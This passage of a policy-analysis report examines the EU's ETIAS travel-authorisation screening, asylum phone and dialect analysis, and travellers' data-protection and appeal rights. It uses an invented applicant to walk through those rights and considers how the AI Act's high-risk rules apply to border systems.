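The ruling interprets the PNR directive, so it does not bind ETIAS directly. Zandstra and Brouwer argue that ETIAS still breaches the limits set in the ruling, because the judges derived them from the Charter, which applies to every EU law. ETIAS would collect data on all visa-exempt travellers, without any objective link between most of them and a risk. It would keep the data for three years if the applicant gets an authorisation and five if not, whereas the court allowed six months for air passengers who raise no suspicion. Zandstra and Brouwer also doubt that human review will be much of a safeguard when the official sees the file only after the system has marked it as risky. The Commission never carried out an impact assessment for the ETIAS proposal, although the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Parliament's civil liberties committee had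 recommended one. González Fuster had complained about this kind of omission in her 2017 chapter on EU security policy.

A government could reply that the PNR scheme searches for criminals among everyone who flies, including EU citizens, whereas ETIAS decides on requests for permission to enter, and states have more freedom to decide whom to admit. It could add that an authorisation lasts for years and the data must be kept while it is valid. These points give some support for storing the data but little for using the indicators, because the ban on discrimination and the need for a comprehensible decision apply whatever the state's reason for screening people.

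The limit on self-learning systems matters because ETIAS may use AI as well as fixed filters. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA has announced this possibility, and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula has warned that "all options are open". But the ruling would not exclude every kind of AI. Its wording covers software that changes its own criteria, so a model that engineers train once and then freeze might be lawful, although the objection about unexplained hits would also apply to it.

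The EU Court of Justice may soon settle part of the dispute. The same Belgian group challenged the 2024 law that set up Belgium's national ETIAS unit, and in December 2025 the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU court. The referral concerns the definition of a security risk as a threat to "public policy, internal security or international relations", according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Cour constitutionnelle (Belgium)* (2026). The group's lawyer, Catherine Forget, says the notion is very badly defined and mixes crime control with immigration control. eucrim's *Case C-846/25* lists further issues, including searches of Europol's data and screening by AI without predefined criteria. The case was still pending in April 2026.

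### Safeguards and a missing launch date

Defenders of ETIAS can point to several protections in the regulation. An official must look at every hit. The Central Unit must assess each indicator before and after using it, and regularly audit how the screening affects fundamental rights. The Guidance Board, whose members include Frontex's fundamental rights officer, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Fundamental Rights Agency, makes recommendations, sees the audits and publishes a yearly report.

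This is more supervision than most of the older databases had at the start. Yet the board can only advise the Screening Board, which is also advisory. González Fuster points out that the Screening Board may ask for guidance on specific issues when it sees fit. Frontex both writes and audits the indicators. The safeguards would be better judged by whether outsiders can compare how often the indicators flag different groups and how often officials then find nothing wrong.

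In a March 2026 report, Frontex said that the risk of not having a data protection impact assessment ready had grown. It blamed continuing "legal uncertainty" on the Commission, which had not delivered legal guidance due in 2024. Statewatch asked the Commission about the delay and got no reply.

The official ETIAS website had given the last quarter of 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since removed that date and says it will announce a new one several months ahead (The Connexion, *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*). Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that the EU wants the EES to be stable first. Frontex and travel industry groups have found more than 150 websites that mislead travellers about ETIAS. No real applicant has been screened yet, so nobody knows whether the discrimination that González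 Fuster warned of will occur, or how well the national units will catch false hits. The delay gives the EU more time to collect and correct overstay statistics.

### Phones, posts and voices

Asylum seekers often arrive without papers. González Fuster notes that several member states changed their laws to let officials seize asylum seekers' phones and analyse the data to establish their identity and travel route. Germany has allowed this since 2017, and a legal challenge was under way when she wrote. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the asylum office may not routinely search phones at the start of the procedure, when less intrusive ways of checking identity are still available.

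The European Asylum Support Office, as the EU's asylum agency was then called, monitored social media and wrote reports on changing migration routes, smugglers' offers and what people were saying about different countries' asylum systems. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor temporarily banned the reports because the agency had no legal basis for them and lacked proper safeguards. The Supervisor was also concerned that people would censor themselves if they thought someone was watching. The reports were about trends and were not decisions on individual claims, so the harm it described fell on a very large number of users, many of whom would never apply for asylum.

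The 2020 study covers these practices in only a few lines. Bellanova and González Fuster discuss dialect recognition in more detail in their 2019 article, a mainly theoretical piece about how security agencies make data usable. The German asylum office tested dialect recognition software in 2017 and introduced it in 2018. The software compares a sample of the applicant's speech with a database of classified voices and suggests where the person may come from. Human experts have done similar work for years, and a 2017 report found that most European countries used language analysis at least occasionally.

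The article's main objection is that the software does not assess what applicants say. Their account counts only after their accent has shown that they come from where they claim. The authors also question the underlying assumption that each person picked up one recognisable way of speaking in one place. Unlike fingerprints, which stay much the same for life, the way people speak changes when they move, marry or talk to an official. The software might easily misjudge the origin of someone who grew up in Aleppo with Kurdish-speaking parents and then spent six years in Istanbul.

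The authors report that the tool met resistance because it was inaccurate, but they give no error rates and do not follow any applicant through the procedure. They also say little in its favour. An applicant who is Syrian but has no passport may welcome any evidence that supports his story, and human analysts can mishear accents too. A caseworker who treats the result as one clue among several will do less harm than one who lets it decide the case, but the article has no evidence on which is more common.

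Its most concrete legal point is that the German authorities can later use audio from an asylum procedure to establish someone's identity in other settings, to prosecute crimes and to prevent threats. An applicant who speaks into a telephone to prove that he is from Aleppo may therefore also be giving the police a voice sample.

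## What a non-citizen can do about a wrong or unfair result

If the Spanish officials refuse Camila, the invented cleaner from Cali whose details matched a risk indicator, she can ask to see her data and have mistakes corrected, complain to a data protection authority, or appeal in Spain. In 2020 González Fuster warned against relying on rights like these, writing that EU data protection law "shall not be assumed to offer enough solid safeguards" against automated decisions and profiling in law enforcement.

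González Fuster argued that nobody had checked the law properly, not that it had failed. Most member states had used their power to restrict GDPR rights, for example to fight crime, but no official overview of these restrictions existed. Under Czech law, an authority could postpone its duties towards the people whose data it held simply by notifying the data protection authority. González Fuster also wanted to know how the rights worked in practice. She cited a survey in which most people in the EU had never heard of their right to a say in automated decisions, which travellers from outside the EU are even less likely to know about.

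### Four laws for one application

González Fuster sets out in a footnote which law applies to each part of the ETIAS process. For Camila, it would work like this:

| What happens | Who handles her data | Which law applies |
|---|---|---|
| The central system stores her form and compares it with the databases, watchlist and indicators | eu-LISA and Frontex | The data protection regulation for EU bodies |
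| Staff check the hit | Frontex | The same regulation |
| Officials assess her file | Spain's national unit | The GDPR, or the Law Enforcement Directive if the authority assessing it does so to fight terrorism or other serious crime |
| Officials grant or refuse the authorisation | Spain's national unit | Always the GDPR |
| A guard checks her at the airport | Spanish border authorities | The GDPR |
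| Investigators later search her application in a serious criminal case | Spanish police, or Europol | The Law Enforcement Directive for the police, the Europol Regulation for Europol |

The third and fourth rows are the hardest for a traveller to follow. Different laws can apply to the assessment and the decision, even within one office, depending on why an official opened the file, and Camila cannot see that reason. Her rights can differ too, because the GDPR includes a right to object to some processing and the directive does not. She would also have to complain to the Spanish data protection authority about Spain's national unit, but to the European Data Protection Supervisor about Frontex.

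The Supervisor warned that people would find it very hard to use their rights under ETIAS. Frontex must publish general information that refers to all four laws, but González Fuster doubted that this would tell applicants which rights apply to which step. Some of the complexity is justified, because police investigating a terrorist suspect cannot always let the suspect read the file. The GDPR always governs the final decision, so Camila at least knows which law applies to the refusal.

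### The rights that applicants do not hear about

The ETIAS Regulation requires the authorities to tell people, when they apply, how to see, correct, delete or restrict the use of their data. González Fuster noticed that this list omits two GDPR rights. Article 21 lets people object to certain processing, including profiling. Article 22 protects them from decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The list also omits the equivalent rights in the regulation for EU bodies.

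For someone who fits a risk indicator, these rights matter most. Camila really is 26, lives in Cali and works as a cleaner, so she has nothing to correct. She objects to what the system inferred from accurate data.

The ETIAS Regulation does not take the two rights away by leaving them off a list. Under Article 23 of the GDPR, a law can restrict them only expressly and with safeguards. The GDPR also has its own rules on telling people about the right to object and about automated decisions, so Spain may have to mention them anyway. But Camila loses the chance to learn about them from the notice she is most likely to read.

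It is less clear whether Article 22 would help her. In 2020 González Fuster reported that lawyers disagreed about whether it bans certain automated decisions or only gives people a right to invoke, and whether it was useful in practice. The EU's Court of Justice settled part of this in *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could not explain the score, and the agency could deny having made a decision. They also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

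ETIAS has a similar division of work, with a central system producing the hit and a national unit deciding. But in the SCHUFA case, according to the German court that referred it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, whereas ETIAS officials may not refuse someone automatically because of a hit. Camila has a good argument that the hit was the real decision if Spain refuses nearly everyone the indicators flag. If Spain approves most of them, its officials are probably not drawing strongly on the hits. There are no refusal rates yet because ETIAS is not running.

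Spain could reply that Article 22 allows automated decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. That argument would work for automatic approvals, which the ETIAS Regulation provides for, but hardly for refusals, for which the Regulation requires an individual assessment. Article 22 also may not cover the hit itself, because Frontex and eu-LISA come under the regulation for EU bodies. That regulation's article on automated decisions is very similar, though, so the ruling would probably apply to it too.

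The right to object is weaker, because an authority can keep processing the data if it shows compelling grounds, and the right does not apply where a law obliges the authority to process the data. Even if Camila's objection succeeded, the Spanish authorities might tell her that they cannot authorise a trip they have not screened.

### Correcting the data

Many people have something to correct. Karaiskou and Vavoula list misspelt names, wrong nationalities and guessed birth dates among the known errors in the older databases. In Eurodac, officials could not change a registration number, so after a mistake they had to register the person again, which left two records. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) has warned that the Entry/Exit System will always produce some false results, and that even a tiny error rate affects many people in a system of that size.

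González Fuster cites a 2015 FRA survey of travellers. The agency carried out more than a thousand interviews at seven crossing points in six member states, according to Biometric Update's *EU agency to release research on fundamental rights concerns regarding biometrics*. eu-LISA's *Smart Borders Pilot* (2015) reports that most respondents thought they would be unable to cross the border if the system malfunctioned, and that half thought a mistake in their data would be difficult to correct. Most did not think biometrics threatened their dignity, and they tended not to see fingerprints or facial images as a threat to their privacy, though iris scans worried them more. González Fuster mentions the worries about reliability but not these more favourable answers. The survey was about biometric checks and took place before the Commission had proposed ETIAS, so it is only indirect evidence of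 what travellers think of risk indicators.

Under the ETIAS Regulation, an applicant can send a correction request to Frontex's Central Unit or to the national unit that handled the application. The unit that receives the request must reply within 30 days. If the data are wrong or unlawfully stored, the unit must correct or delete them without delay. If it disagrees, it must explain why in writing and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. The applicant can then complain to the relevant data protection authority or go to court. National courts hear cases against national units, and the EU's Court of Justice hears cases against Frontex.

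For the older systems, people have to find the right national authority, often from another continent and in a foreign language. Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the single contact point at Frontex, but they fear that Frontex will pass requests to the national units in bulk, and that applicants who challenge a refusal by Frontex will have to start again with a member state. These are predictions, since the office has not yet handled a request, but the overlapping duties in the regulation make them plausible.

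Between September 2011 and December 2015, people made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the VIS, and even fewer to correct or delete them. In one FRA study, only 11% of about 570 visa applicants said the application form had told them how the authorities would use their data. Some people may also fear that a request will count against their next application. A low number of requests is therefore poor evidence that the data are accurate.

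### Appealing against a refusal

Camila would do better to appeal against the refusal. She must do this in the member state that refused her, under that state's procedures, so she would probably need a Spanish lawyer even though she only planned a two-week holiday.

She would also need to know why Spain refused her. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), a case about two visa refusals, the Court of Justice held that an authority must give the essence of its reasons, not just pick a ground from a standard list. In its 2022 ruling on air passenger data, the Court added that people must be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. If the case goes to court, the judge and the person concerned must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, except where state security is at stake.

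The ETIAS refusal form partly meets this standard. Applicants can see from it whether certain SIS alerts caused the refusal, or whether another member state objected and which one. Officials must also fill in a free-text box with facts and further reasons. But one of the standard grounds is that the applicant poses an "illegal immigration risk", and Karaiskou and Vavoula doubt that officials will write much more in the box. Camila might never learn that an indicator was involved.

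The visa form is worse. It has 17 boxes, and a hit from the new visa risk indicators could lead officials to tick any of four, including the one for "reasonable doubts" about whether the applicant will leave on time. The space for further remarks appears to be optional.

Authorities keep the indicators secret so that applicants cannot adapt their answers. This concern is reasonable for occupation and education, which people can misstate, but less so for age and nationality, which are in the passport. Karaiskou and Vavoula propose a compromise for both systems. The refusal would explain in plain language how the screening works and why it flagged the applicant, without listing the indicators. It would also give the facts the official considered and, if the hit came from another database, name that database. This seems workable, and it is close to what the court already requires.

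### What the AI Act adds

In their 2021 study of the proposed AI Act, González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters argued that EU law treats biometric data mainly as a way to identify people, and so misses uses that affect their rights without identifying them. A camera that judges whether a traveller looks nervous would be an example. The abstract published by LSTS does not mention the EU databases, but the proposal would have exempted any AI in them that was in use within a year of the Act taking effect, unless later changes to the databases' own laws significantly altered the AI.

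The final Act, adopted in 2024, is stricter. It classes four border uses of AI as high-risk:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess whether a person who wants to enter, or has entered, poses a security, health or irregular migration risk;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks on travel documents.

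Developers of high-risk systems must test them, document them and design them for human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, which is roughly what Camila needs. She could also complain to the authority that supervises the system.

All this depends on whether ETIAS uses AI. The Act does not cover simple rules that people write and a computer applies, and Frontex denies that the ETIAS screening involves AI. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite an unpublished 2022 eu-LISA report on using AI to search border statistics for risky groups. Frontex could turn the AI tool's findings into ordinary filters. It is unclear whether the tool would count as high-risk, because it assesses groups and the Act refers to the risk posed by a person.

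Border authorities also register their high-risk AI systems in a closed section of the EU's database, so travellers and researchers cannot look them up. Normally two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this at borders if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The preamble justifies the waiver by the special nature of policing, migration and border work, but this gives little reason to think that one official will catch as many mistakes as two.

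The third concession is extra time: under Article 111 of the AI Act, AI components of the large EU databases that are in use before 2 August 2027 need not comply until the end of 2030. The preamble presents this deadline as a form of public accountability, because most high-risk systems already in use never have to comply unless their design changes significantly. That is a fair point, but the EU databases can keep someone out of Europe, unlike most private companies' old software.

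The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone the main rules for high-risk uses, including the four border uses, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for the EU databases stays the same. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, late national supervision and compliance that had become more burdensome than expected. Other high-risk systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply.

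If eu-LISA puts an AI component into service in July 2027 for ETIAS, which is not yet running, it has more than three years to make the component comply, but a component put into service in January 2028 must comply at once.

### Her recommendations and the final law

González Fuster's writing on the databases appears to end in 2021, so her 2020 recommendations are the best guide to what she might think of the final Act. She wanted lawmakers to consider special rules for facial recognition and for algorithmic decisions in law enforcement. The Act goes some way towards this by restricting live facial recognition by the police in public places and listing the border uses as high-risk. It bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with some exceptions, but not at borders.

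She also warned against writing general rules for trustworthy AI and then undermining them with exemptions for law enforcement. Where authorities need secrecy, she wanted other forms of supervision to compensate. She cited Council of Europe guidelines under which authorities publish their assessments of a system's effect on human rights and put confidential details in an annex for supervisors. The closed register lets supervisors see the systems but gives the public no comparable information.

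The 2026 changes may help a little with discrimination. They let organisations that develop or use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But they do not require authorities to look for bias in the systems they use, and the ETIAS form does not collect ethnic origin.

González Fuster recommended much more openness about EU-funded security research, whose subjects included autonomous robots at borders. This recommendation has less to do with the Act, which largely exempts research. One project, TENSOR, developed software to detect terrorist activity online and ended in November 2019. Eight months later, its website listed four public reports. None was about the legal and ethical framework, and she could not download any of them.
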